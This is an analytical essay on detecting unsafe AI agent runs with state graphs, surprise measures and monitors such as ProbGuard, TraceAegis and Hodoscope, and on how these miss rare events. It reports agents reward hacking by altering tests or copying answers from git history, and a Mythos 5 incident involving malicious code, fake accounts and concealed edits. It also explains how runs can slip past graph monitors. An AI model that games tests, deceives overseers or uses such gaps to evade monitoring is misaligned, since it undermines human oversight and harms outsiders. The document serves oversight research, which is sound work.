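In process mining, conformance checking means comparing a run with a model of how the work should go. The simplest method is replay fitness. An alignment is more informative because it compares the run with the closest path the model allows and lists the steps that appear in only one of them.

Suppose the company in the fictional log expects its agent to read, edit, test and submit, repeating the edits and tests as needed. An alignment of an untested run would show one missing step, "test", just before "submit". All 97 untested runs deviate from this plan, even though they make up nearly a tenth of all runs. The three runs that altered the test file deviate too, because the plan has no such step. But the plan also has no step for looking something up in the documentation, so a run that did this would deviate as well.

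A narrower rule, such as "always test after the last edit", would cause fewer false alarms but would miss the three runs that altered the test file, since they all ran the tests afterward. A rule against changing test files would catch them only if someone had thought to write it.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same choice in monitoring teams of agents. The system draws a graph of which agents and tools may interact. A language model then uses the system's configuration to predict normal paths and possible attacks, and security experts review the results. The paper warns that treating every run outside the predicted normal paths as an attack would cause many false positives. SentinelAgent therefore looks for paths that match a list of suspected attacks, so somebody has to foresee an attack for the system to detect it.

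Even a listed attack can follow a normal path. One of the paper's two case studies is an email assistant that answers routine messages on its own. In one attack, a malicious email gets the assistant to send a reply containing false information. The message goes from the inbox to a classifier, then to the agent that writes replies, then to the outgoing mail, exactly as a legitimate message would. Only checks on the content, such as the email's text and the recipient's address, can distinguish the attack from normal use. The paper gives no detection or false alarm rates.

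### Surprise

Past runs provide a reference, so nobody has to write one. The usual way to compare a step with them is to compute its surprise, −log₂ p, where p is the transition's probability in the graph. Surprise rises by one bit each time p halves.

| Transition | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|
| edit→test | 1,200/1,300 | 0.1 |
| test→submit | 903/1,203 | 0.4 |
| test→edit | 300/1,203 | 2.0 |
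| edit→submit | 97/1,300 | 3.7 |
| edit→alter test | 3/1,300 | 8.8 |

A reviewer who opened every run with a transition above five bits would find exactly the three bad ones. The threshold works so well because the fictional log has only one very rare transition, which happens to be the harmful one. Real logs have many harmless rare transitions. In Dar's corpus, for example, the least probable runs mostly ended in correct verdicts.

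Averaging the surprise over a whole run can hide a single strange step. Runs in the SWE-agent data average 87 steps, so one transition of 8.8 bits would add only 0.1 bits to a typical run's average. The highest surprise in a run is better for detecting such a step, although long runs are more likely to include a rare but harmless one.

A transition that never occurred has a probability of zero and therefore infinite surprise. To avoid this, Cho and colleagues add one to every count. The transition edit→alter test then has a probability of 4/1,305 in the fictional log, which has five labels, and a surprise of 8.3 bits. The transition edit→read, which never occurred, has a probability of 1/1,305 and a surprise of 10.3 bits. An agent that reread the code after editing it would therefore look more suspicious than one that altered the test file.

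The opposite error occurs when a bad behavior is common. Suppose the 600 simplest runs had also altered the test file before testing. The edit→alter test transition would then have a count of 603, and edit→test would have 600. Each would have a surprise of 1.1 bits, and altering the test file would rank as the most normal step after an edit.

### The chance of reaching an unsafe state

Surprise describes a step the agent has already taken. The same probabilities can also be used to estimate whether an agent will reach a particular state later. Let e be the chance that an agent at "edit" ever reaches "alter test", and let t be the same chance for an agent at "test". An agent that has submitted is finished, so its chance is zero. This gives two equations:

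e = 3/1,300 + (1,200/1,300) × t

t = (300/1,203) × e

An agent at "edit" either alters the test file next or moves to "test", from which it may return to "edit" and alter the file later. Substituting the second equation into the first gives e = 0.00231/(1 − 0.230), or about 0.3%, and t is about 0.07%.

A state graph with fixed probabilities like these is a Markov chain. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses one to warn of danger before it happens. An expert first defines the unsafe state and the facts that make up each state. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, so each state records whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the ten minutes are up. The program learns the probabilities from past runs. It then checks a new run against both the expert's rule and this history,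 and intervenes when the chance of staying safe falls below a threshold.

ProbGuard would not help with the fictional log. At "edit", an agent has a 99.7% chance of never altering the test file. If ProbGuard warned whenever that chance was below 90%, it would give no warning, and if the threshold were 99.8%, it would warn in every run. Such forecasts are useful only if some earlier state makes the unsafe act much more likely, as leaving the kitchen with the stove on does.

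Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, and learned the probabilities from 30 runs of each task.

| Response to a warning | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
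| Warn the agent and let it replan | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but mainly by stopping almost everything. Without the monitor, the unsafe and completion rates add up to 100%, so each run seems to have been either unsafe or completed. At the strictest setting, 87% of runs were neither. Of the remaining runs, 20% were unsafe, about half the rate without the monitor. Warning the agent instead led to a similar unsafe share (23%) and let it complete more than four times as many tasks.

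The other test used Apollo, a self-driving system that does not rely on a language model. At a threshold of 30%, the monitor gave a warning in all seven scenarios before the violation occurred and raised no false alarms on safe drives. But in three scenarios, the warning came less than a second before the violation. Higher thresholds gave earlier warnings, up to 38.7 seconds ahead, but the false alarm rate rose to 75% at a threshold of 50% and 100% at 70%.

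The estimates also rest on little data. The researchers used 30 runs per driving scenario, but they would have needed 185 to 1,016 to formally guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a forecast was within ten percentage points of the truth. Even then, the guarantee would hold only if the states included everything in the agent's history that affects what it does next.

Cho and colleagues later tried the method on five datasets that had no expert-written facts. They used activity labels as states and treated the labels most associated with failed runs as unsafe. Even with the best of 20 settings for each dataset, the average AUROC for predicting failure was only 0.64. This tested task failure, not safety, but it suggests that much of ProbGuard's value comes from the expert's choice of states.

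### Checking content as well as order

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to learn the conditions for each step from past runs. It first arranges an agent's tools in levels, based on the order in which normal runs call them, and splits each run into short units. For a clinic's triage agent, one unit might be "look up the symptoms, analyse the description, consult orthopaedics". A patient with ankle pain and anxiety needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and *TraceAegis* accepts them in either order. It flags a new run if the run contains a unit that never occurred in past runs.

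If the order is familiar, the program checks the content. The language model has summarised when agents took each path, for example that knee pain and arm pain led to orthopaedics. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would pass the check on order but fail the check on content.

In the clinic test, the program with DeepSeek-V3 found 141 of 150 abnormal runs with unfamiliar sequences and 148 of 150 with familiar sequences but the wrong content. Without the learned rules, it found 120 of the first group and 113 of the second. The result for the second group is more important because a monitor that checks only the order of steps will pass a bad run whose order looks usual.

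Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find security flaws. The program detected 132 of 140 runs that testers had deliberately disrupted. In one kind of attack, the agent wrote its report before checking the flaw. In another, it kept the usual order but ran a script that opened an outside connection. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the program flagged the company's ordinary runs.

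TraceAegis depends on a history free of unsafe runs. By design, new runs can add to the relationships it has learned between tools but cannot remove any. If an unsafe run gets into the history, TraceAegis will permanently accept that order of steps, although its content check may still catch a repeat.

### Predicting failure from a graph

When Cho and colleagues deleted steps from real runs, their graphs often failed to detect the deletion in other customer-service tasks as well as telecom. The graphs accepted 23% of airline runs and 20% of retail runs with one step missing, compared with 2% to 3% on two sets of coding runs. A deletion goes undetected when the graph already has an arrow from the step before the missing one to the step after it. In the fictional log, removing the test from "read, edit, test, submit" leaves "read, edit, submit", a route that 97 runs took.

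The graphs also accept any run that ends early, because every state can be the last. An agent that skips a final check therefore gets a perfect score. Replacing one step with another was easier to detect, but 19% to 23% of these replacements went undetected on four of the seven datasets.

Unsurprisingly, then, replay fitness could not predict which runs would fail, with an AUROC of about 0.50. Cho and colleagues did much better with a classifier trained on runs with known outcomes. For each state, it used the number of visits, message length, error rate and timing. It also used five measures of surprise, including the average, the maximum and the change between the two halves of the run. On new runs, its AUROC was highest on the telecom tasks, at 0.941, and was 0.894 on *ATBench*, the only dataset with safety labels.

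The *ATBench* result shows that a classifier can learn to recognise unsafe runs from many labeled examples, but it does not show that unsafe runs are surprising. When Cho and colleagues used only the average surprise of the transitions on the SWE-agent data, the AUROC was 0.452, slightly worse than guessing. On *ATBench*, a simpler classifier that used run length and transition patterns, but not message lengths or error rates, scored 0.703. Some of the signal therefore probably comes from information the graph's arrows leave out.

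The classifiers also performed worse when the training and test runs came from different models. On the customer-service tasks, the average AUROC was 0.877 with the same model and 0.786 with different ones. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, similarly use labeled mistakes to warn agents before they act, but their labels cover task errors, such as repeating an action, rather than unsafe acts.

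Cho and colleagues also built a monitor that raises an alarm during a run if the agent keeps returning to the same states. On the SWE-agent data, it fired on average about a third of the way through. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.9%. Its recall, the share of failing runs it caught, was 95.5%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.904.

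About 84% of the runs failed, so a monitor that flagged every run would have a precision of 84% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.914. The real monitor did slightly worse. Its figures imply that it also flagged about 84% of the successful runs, so its flags gave the reviewer almost no help in identifying failures. On the retail tasks, a flagged run was even slightly less likely to have failed than a run chosen at random.

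The graph did contain some early information about whether a run would fail. Ranking runs by their first quarter gave an AUROC of 0.66, a measure that does not depend on how many runs fail. A much stricter alarm caught 11.3% of the failures, about 38 runs, with no false alarms, whereas 38 runs chosen at random would have included about six successes. The monitor could therefore help a developer stop a few failing runs early, but these results are not evidence that graphs can detect unsafe runs.

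### Other attempts at the same task

Comparing runs of different tasks can make an ordinary response to an unusual request look like a deviation. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by running an agent ten times on one task and merging the runs into a graph. Each state includes the current situation and what the agent has already learned or done. For each state, the program calculates the share of pairs of runs in which the agent chose the same action both times.

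In one example, an agent has to put a salt shaker in a cabinet. In five of ten attempts it begins by looking around, and in the other five it goes straight to a countertop. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 20 have the same first action (ten pairs in each group), so the consistency at the starting state is 20/45, or 0.44. Once the agent reaches the countertop where the salt shaker is, it takes the same actions in every attempt, so the consistency is 1. All ten attempts succeeded, so the early disagreement was harmless.

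To score the whole task, the program multiplies each state's consistency by the number of attempts that visited it, adds up the results and divides by the total number of actions. States that only one attempt visited count as zero. Across three models and three benchmarks, this score had an average AUROC of 0.811 for predicting whether an agent would succeed in at least half of its attempts, compared with 0.769 for asking the agent how confident it was.

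The scores of individual states may be more useful to a reviewer than the total. If one attempt out of ten altered a test file while the other nine ran the tests, the graph would show where that attempt departed from the rest. But the reviewer would need to have that attempt already. If an agent alters the file in 0.3% of runs, ten new attempts have only a 3% chance of including one where it does. Repeating a task is also expensive, and it requires a safe copy of the environment if the agent sends emails or spends money.

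Agreement between attempts doesn't prove good behaviour either. On WebShop, the simulated online store, agents sometimes failed all ten attempts in much the same way, and the average AUROC was only 0.67. Ma and colleagues warn against using consistency alone to authorise actions with serious consequences. An agent that read a colleague's private messages in every attempt would get a perfect consistency score at that state.

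### How many alarms are false

Whatever reference a run is compared with, most alarms will be false if unsafe runs are rare enough. Suppose a detector flags a share d of unsafe runs and a share f of safe ones. If three of 1,000 runs are unsafe, it will raise on average 3d true alarms and 997f false ones, so the reviewer will read about 332 × f/d false alarms for each true one.

In the clinic test with DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of abnormal runs, and its other scores imply that it flagged 3.3% of normal ones. Half of the test runs were abnormal, so 97% of its alarms were correct. The table shows what would happen at the same rates if three of 1,000 runs were unsafe. It also covers a second TraceAegis test, on an agent that submits purchase requests, and a hypothetical detector with fewer false alarms.

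| Detector | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged | True alarms | False alarms | False per true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TraceAegis, clinic | 96.3% | 3.3% | 2.9 | 33 | 11 |
| TraceAegis, purchasing | 93.3% | 7.0% | 2.8 | 70 | 25 |
| Hypothetical | 90% | 1% | 2.7 | 10 | 4 |

At the clinic's rates, only 8% of alarms would be correct. The detector could still save a lot of work, since the reviewer would open about 36 runs instead of 1,000, with an 89% chance that they include all three unsafe ones. To keep false alarms from outnumbering true ones, the detector could flag at most 0.29% of safe runs. Showing this accuracy with 95% confidence would take a test of more than 1,000 normal runs with no false alarms, and the clinic test appears to have used 300.

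## How a summary loses rare events

A reviewer can find a rare unsafe act through a state graph only if the graph contains a sign of it. That sign can be missing for five reasons. The labels may merge the act with harmless steps. The drawing software may hide the act because it is rare. The graph may show the act but not the earlier step that made it unsafe. The graph may be built from too few runs to include the act, or the log may lack the information altogether. A remedy for one of these problems often does nothing for another. Lowering the display threshold, for example, can't separate steps that the labels merged.

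### Merging different steps

In the fictional log, three agents altered a test file so that the test would pass. If an analyst labels this step "edit", their runs become "read, edit, edit, test, submit". Only the second "edit" distinguishes them from the 600 simplest runs. Agents often take several similar steps in a row, so the analyst may also collapse repeated labels, which removes that difference. The log then has 603 identical runs and no sign of reward hacking.

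If the analyst keeps the repeats, the graph gains an arrow from "edit" back to itself with a count of three. This is a weak clue because agents have many good reasons to edit twice in a row, so in a real log the three cases would probably be part of a much larger count. The drawing might also omit the arrow. Dar's graphs with eight behaviours show the probability of staying in the same behaviour only if it is above 0.15, and here it is 3/1,303, or about 0.002.

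Better labels would prevent the merge, for example by separating edits to test files from edits to source code, but somebody has to think of the distinction first. Keeping steps that fit no category visible would partly help with unforeseen cases. In Taxi, a step that matches a category but none of its subcategories stays in the parent category. If "edit" had subcategories only for source code and documentation, the three alterations would stay in "edit", where a reviewer could inspect them. This doesn't work if k-means creates the subcategories, because k-means assigns every step to one of them.

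Some methods remove rare categories by design. An experimental method in Taxi uses a decision model to work out categories from the steps, then drops any category with less than a set share of the steps. In the fictional log, a category for altering tests would hold 3 of the 4,506 steps, or 0.07%, so almost any threshold would remove it.

### Hiding rare transitions

Suppose the analyst does give "alter test" its own state. A graph of a real log can have hundreds of transitions, so software often hides the rare ones. A rule that hides transitions found in fewer than 1% of runs would remove both the arrow into "alter test" and the arrow out of it, since each occurs in only three of 1,000 runs.

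The rules that researchers use have quite different effects. The table applies three of them, along with the 1% rule, to the fictional log.

| Rule | edit→submit (97) | edit→alter test (3) | alter test→test (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide if in fewer than 1% of runs | shown | hidden | hidden |
| Cho and colleagues: remove if seen exactly once | shown | shown | shown |
| Dar, 8 behaviours: hide if probability is below 0.15 | hidden | hidden | shown |
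| Dar, 29 behaviours: show if seen 80 times, plus each state's strongest way in and out | shown | shown | shown |

The 0.15 rule hides the most. A transition out of "edit" must occur at least 195 times to appear, so the rule removes all 97 untested submissions. It keeps the arrow leading from "alter test", which has a probability of 100%, but hides the arrow leading to it. No state can have more than six outgoing arrows under this rule, which makes the drawing easy to read and suits Dar's purpose of comparing the usual styles of four agents.

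The rule of 80 occurrences preserves rare states because it keeps each state's strongest incoming transition. "Alter test" has only one incoming transition, so the rule keeps it. But the rule doesn't protect rare transitions between common states. Dar's corpus has about 2,630 runs per agent. If an agent moved directly from one common behaviour to another in 79 of them, or 3%, the drawing could leave that transition out.

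Cho and colleagues' filter keeps everything here, partly by luck. If agents alter the test file in 0.3% of runs on average, a new set of 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of containing no such run and a 15% chance of containing exactly one, which the filter would probably remove.

Hidden transitions can leave a discrepancy in the counts. Under the 1% rule, the arrows into "test" add up to 1,200 and the arrows out of it to 1,203. Few reviewers would check these totals, and they couldn't if the software recalculated the numbers after filtering. Replacing the hidden transitions with a single expandable arrow, labeled "other" and showing its count, would be safer.

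Software could rank transitions by possible harm as well as by count. Suppose a company gives skipping a test a severity of 1 and altering a test a severity of 100. If 97 runs skip the test and 3 alter it, multiplying severity by the number of runs gives 97 for skipping and 300 for altering, so the rarer event ranks first. The weights are a matter of judgment, and the ranking works only if the harmful act has its own label.

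A reviewer who sees a rare transition still needs to find out what happened. Taxi's interface lists the runs behind each category and shows their steps in order because, as Dar puts it, a cluster is "only as good as the steps it turns out to contain". Linking each transition in the state graph to its runs in the same way would let a reviewer open the three runs directly.

Even harmless rare transitions can be informative. In Dar's corpus, rare transitions into a verdict revealed cases where the agent decided right after a failed read or search. Three of the four agents treated the empty result as evidence that the code was safe. This lowered the share of false alarms they called vulnerable from 47% to 36% but made no difference on real vulnerabilities.

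### Forgetting earlier steps

A graph can show every step and transition and still lose an unsafe run. Suppose an agent is allowed to send summaries of public files to customers but must save summaries of private files internally.

| Runs | Steps in order |
|---:|---|
| 500 | read private file, summarize, save |
| 500 | read public file, summarize, send |
| 1 | read private file, summarize, send |

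The last run is a leak, but each of its transitions occurs 501 times. No display threshold would single it out. The arrows out of "summarize" don't depend on which file the agent read, so the probability of the leaking path is

(501/1,001) × 1 × (501/1,001) ≈ 0.25.

The graph implies that about a quarter of all runs leak a private file, when only one did. A reviewer who had only the graph could not tell this log from one with 251 leaks. The two logs would produce the same graph if, of the other runs in the second log, 250 saved a summary of a private file, 250 saved a summary of a public one and 250 sent a summary of a public one.

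Measuring surprise doesn't help find the leaking run either. Its total surprise is 1.997 bits, slightly less than the 2.000 bits of every other run in the log. Its replay fitness would be 1 even on a graph built without it. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a run designed to evade the graph can still replay if it keeps to familiar pairs of steps.

Dar's finding that the step before the current one adds at most 0.02 bits doesn't rule out such leaks, because that figure is an average over all steps. In the example, knowing which file the agent read removes almost the full bit of uncertainty about what follows "summarize". But if "summarize" were one of every 100 steps in a larger log, and history made no difference at the other steps, the average gain would be only 0.01 bits.

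Whether earlier steps seem to matter also depends on what a test measures. When Cho and colleagues based their measures of surprise on the last two labels instead of only the last one, the average AUROC for predicting failure fell by 0.021. But methods that used more of the earlier steps predicted the next step better, and the best one lowered the average uncertainty across five datasets from 0.93 bits to 0.73. Neither of these averages would reveal an individual forbidden path.

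One remedy is to split "summarize" into two states, one for agents that have read a private file and one for agents that haven't. The transition from the first state to "send" then has a count of one and a surprise of 9 bits. But a filter that removes transitions seen only once would now delete it, so this remedy works only if the software keeps rare transitions.

Remembering one more step would be enough in this example, but not if the agent translated the summary before sending it. A dependency graph avoids the problem by following the information itself, provided the program can recover the link.

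### Too few runs

A graph can include only what happened in the runs used to build it. Cho and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough. If a transition occurs in a share p of all runs, the chance that N independent runs all lack it is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e⁻ᴺᵖ. If there are r transitions and each occurs in at least a share p of runs, the chance of missing one or more is at most r × e⁻ᴺᵖ. To keep that chance below δ, an analyst needs

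N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ).

The SWE-agent graph has 51 transitions. For a 95% chance of seeing all of them (δ = 0.05), the formula gives 693 runs if the rarest transition occurs in 1% of runs, and about 69,300 if it occurs in 0.01%. The rarity of the rarest transition matters much more than the number of transitions. Doubling the number of transitions to 102 raises the 693 runs only to 763, while halving the rarest transition's frequency doubles them.

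These figures are somewhat optimistic for a real log. Runs are not fully independent, and Cho and colleagues found that this raised the number of runs needed by about 11% on average. The analyst also needs more runs if the software removes transitions seen only once. For a 95% chance that all 51 occur in at least two runs, the analyst would need about 920 runs instead of 693. A new model or kind of task can also add transitions that were in none of the earlier runs, however many the analyst collected.

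In the SWE-agent runs, rare commands kept adding new states until about run 1,200, although the main cycle of searching, editing and running code was visible after 80 runs and replay fitness levelled off within the first few hundred. An analyst who stopped when fitness levelled off would have missed some of these states.

Sampling can also cause merging. For large collections, Taxi by default uses only a sample of steps to place the centres of its k-means clusters. If the sample contained a tenth of the steps, there would be a 73% chance that it included none of the three alterations. The alterations would then not affect where the centres were placed, and each would be assigned to the nearest cluster.

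Reading complete runs chosen at random avoids the problems caused by labels, thresholds and missing history, because the reviewer sees the original record. It works well for common problems. If 10% of runs are unsafe, a sample of 50 has a 99% chance of including at least one, even if the unsafe runs look normal in the graph. It works poorly for rare problems, such as the three bad runs in the fictional log. A reviewer who reads 50 runs from that log has only a 14% chance of finding one of the three, and would have to read 631 for a 95% chance. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 50 runs can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 6% of all runs are bad.

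A reviewer can do better than random reading by using the graph to choose some of the runs. In the fictional log, reading up to five runs for each of the nine transitions would take at most 38 runs and would include all three bad ones. This works only if "alter test" has its own label and the software keeps its transitions. If "alter test" shared a label with "edit", the reviewer would be no more likely to find the bad runs than by reading at random, so it makes sense to split the time between runs chosen from the graph and runs chosen at random.

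### What the log leaves out

No choice of labels can recover information that the log never contained. Suppose a log records that an agent ran a script called "cleanup" but not what the script did. If the script deleted a customer's backups, the graph would still show only "run script". The remedy is to also record the effects of actions, such as which files changed.

In other cases the record exists, but the analyst doesn't include it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for times when the company's Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. The company later realised that the scan had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access, and this set contained a fourth incident. No graph of the transcripts in the first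 scan could have shown the fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

So far, agents don't seem to have caused such gaps by tampering with their own records. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) catalogues 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. No agent in these cases effectively erased evidence from its logs or disabled a monitor. However, a successful erasure would be less likely to reach the catalogue, and according to the catalogue, companies may not have noticed or reported more serious cases.

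Some harm arises only from the combined effect of several runs. Suppose a company requires approval to export more than 100 customer records, and ten runs each export 100. Every run follows the rule, but together they export 1,000 records without approval. A pooled graph shows ten ordinary exports because its arrows connect steps only within a run. To see the problem, an analyst would have to add up the exports or connect runs that used the same customer list.

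### A real attack and the labels that would show it

All five losses are relevant to an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times with seven models in July 2026. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was the model in nine of those ten runs and in 43 of the 122 overall, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

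In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI discovered the attack only because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

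AISI's accounts don't describe a state graph of these runs, so any claim about what one would have shown is an inference. What it showed would have depended mostly on its labels.

| Labels based on | How the attack would probably appear | Easy to notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | "run command", "open web page" | No |
| Actions | "create account", "submit code", "post comment" | Probably, in a network exercise |
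| Actions and who owns the target | "submit code to an outside project" | Yes |
| The agent's own description | "approach a planted persona" | No |

Labeling actions would help because an agent attacking a simulated network has little reason to open accounts or propose changes to public software. The same labels would look ordinary for a software development agent. Including the target's owner in the label makes the breach clear in either setting, but someone has to supply a reliable list of what belongs to the exercise.

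The agent's own words would be the worst basis for labeling steps in the state graph. In long runs, the software periodically replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's October account (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reports that these summaries used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. A program that labeled steps from the summaries would copy the mistake. When the researchers later asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a file called CLAUDE.md as a sign of a planted target, although human developers who use AI coding assistants commonly have such a file.

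Labels for expressed concern would also be unreliable. In simulated continuations of the attack, models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked. Asking the model afterward wouldn't help either. When the summary contained 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real outsider, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every sample.

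Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded five stages of an attack. These range from investigating an outside target, through creating a fake identity and influencing a human reviewer, to delivering malicious code. The stages would make good labels because they describe what the agent does to outsiders, whichever tool it uses. However, the researchers chose them after seeing the attack, while an analyst in early July would have had to think of them in advance.

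Even with these labels, a filter could remove the evidence. If the agent submitted malicious code only in the worst run, that step occurred in 1 of 122 runs (0.8%), and a 1% rule would hide it. In the simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, which any graph would show. A later model, Mythos 5.1, did so in 1 of 300 runs (0.3%), so a filter that removes transitions seen only once could delete that attempt.

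A summary can also lose the connection between the fake accounts. If the state doesn't record that the same agent controls both, a comment urging the maintainer to accept the code looks like an independent opinion. Reading a random sample of runs would have been a reasonable way to detect the incident, but not to find the worst run. A sample of ten would have had a 59% chance of including at least one run with an unsanctioned action, but only an 8% chance of including the one with the malicious code.

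Part of the incident was visible only by comparing runs. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used them. A graph of one of those later runs might show this only as "log in to account". An analyst could trace the account to the run that created it only if the labels or the underlying records kept the account's name.

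## Finding rare behaviour by comparing groups and searching clusters

A reviewer can also use groups of similar steps as an index to find a few steps worth reading, then judge those steps from the original record. Groups used this way don't have to describe how agents usually work. The reviewer can still find a rare behaviour if it ends up in a group they open.

These systems group steps or whole runs by similarity, and most don't show transitions. Their results are therefore evidence about a state graph's states but not its transitions.

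### How Hodoscope compares groups

Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) observe in *Hodoscope* that agents often misbehave unevenly. One model may exploit a loophole that others miss, or a model may cheat on one benchmark but not on another. Their program, also called Hodoscope, therefore compares two or more groups of runs and points the reviewer to actions that are more common in one group than in the others, without anyone having to define misbehaviour in advance.

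A language model first summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason. The summary omits file and project names, so a search for a function gets nearly the same summary in any codebase. The program then embeds each summary and places it on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, which puts similar items close together.

Finally, the program estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map and subtracts the average density of the other groups:

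Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_h(p),

where f_g(p) is the density of group g at point p, K is the number of groups, and the sum covers every other group h. Suppose one model has 2% of its actions in a small region, while four other models average 0.2% there. The difference is 1.8 percentage points, and the map shows the region in red. If all five models had 2% of their actions there, the difference would be zero.

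A reviewer can click on any point to read the original action, or follow an order the program suggests. The order starts where the difference is largest, then favours actions that are both distinctive and far from those already chosen, so the reviewer doesn't read the same behaviour repeatedly.

Summarizing and embedding 11,855 actions cost about $35. At that rate, the 87,140 steps in Dar's corpus would cost about $260 if they were about as long as those actions.

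### Copied answers on Commit0

Commit0 is a benchmark in which most of the code is removed from a software project and an agent has to rewrite it. Its designers had left each project's git history in place. This history records earlier versions of the code, so an agent could find the original there and copy it.

Zhong and colleagues discovered this by comparing 15 models. MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of actions in which it looked through git history, and the researchers found the copying when they opened a few of them. They told the benchmark's maintainers, who removed the history and retested the affected models.

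| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---:|---:|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests there were 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from passing eight tasks to three, and the other four models each passed two fewer. A drop of two could happen by chance when an agent repeats a benchmark, so the scores alone are weaker evidence about those four. Both MiniMax models also took more than three times as long after the fix, which makes sense if they now had to write the code themselves.

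The researchers also used Hodoscope to look for two kinds of cheating that others had already documented. In one case, an outdated setup of SWE-bench had let a model called iQuest-Coder see future fixes in the git history. The cluster of actions that ran "git log" contained only 79 of the model's 4,006 actions (2.0%), but it stood out on the map.

The other case was ImpossibleBench, which contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. The researchers compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. They found separate clusters for changing tests, adding special cases to the code and keeping hidden variables to satisfy the tests.

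In each of the three investigations, the researchers spent less than ten minutes reviewing and opened at most 12 actions. They had built the tool themselves, so these times may not apply to other reviewers.

### How soon a bad action appears

To measure how much reading this saves, Zhong and colleagues wrote strict rules that identify clear cases of misbehaviour, such as editing a test file on ImpossibleBench. They then counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first case. The table shows the average position of that case over ten trials, each using a random half of the actions.

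| Method | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench (iQuest) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| HDBSCAN | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| *Share of actions that were bad* | *17.3%* | *1.1%* | *3.3%* |

Hodoscope reached a bad action 6 to 23 times sooner than random reading. But comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two benchmarks, Hodoscope did almost as well when it started instead with the densest parts of one model's map.

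Comparison is also unusually easy on ImpossibleBench because one group of tasks rewards cheating and the other doesn't, so the researchers already knew where cheating was likely. A company that monitors ordinary work might have to try several comparisons, such as new and old models or different customers, before finding a problem. The ranks also apply only if the reviewer is already reading the right group. A reviewer who read one action from each of the 15 models on Commit0 in turn could need up to 15 actions to reach the first bad one.

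Summaries helped most on SWE-bench. Without them, actions tend to cluster by project, because the raw text is full of project names and code. A search through Django's git history can then be placed far from the same kind of search in another project. Weaker models from 2024 produced summaries and embeddings about as well, with average ranks of 2 to 4.

A summary, like a broad label, may remove the detail that makes an action unsafe. The language model also has to guess why the agent acted, and if it guesses an innocent reason, a harmful action could end up in a harmless cluster.

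### Why clustering did worse than random

In this test, HDBSCAN found clusters among the other groups' actions. The program then ranked the target group's actions from worst to best fit with those clusters. Zhong and colleagues even used the known bad actions to choose the best minimum cluster size for each benchmark, which a real reviewer couldn't do.

The method still averaged rank 87 on SWE-bench, compared with 29 for random reading. The HDBSCAN ranking depended only on whether an action was unlike the other models' actions. It gave no extra weight to strange actions that the model had repeated, so harmless oddities could rank above the cluster of "git log" commands. The rank also varied a lot between trials (standard deviation 45).

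A version of Hodoscope that chose actions only for being far apart on the map had a similar problem. It averaged ranks of 11, 149 and 40, worse than random order on all three benchmarks. Spreading choices evenly across the map shows the reviewer many isolated actions, but the bad actions in these tests were not isolated, because they were habits of one model, or of one model on one set of tasks.

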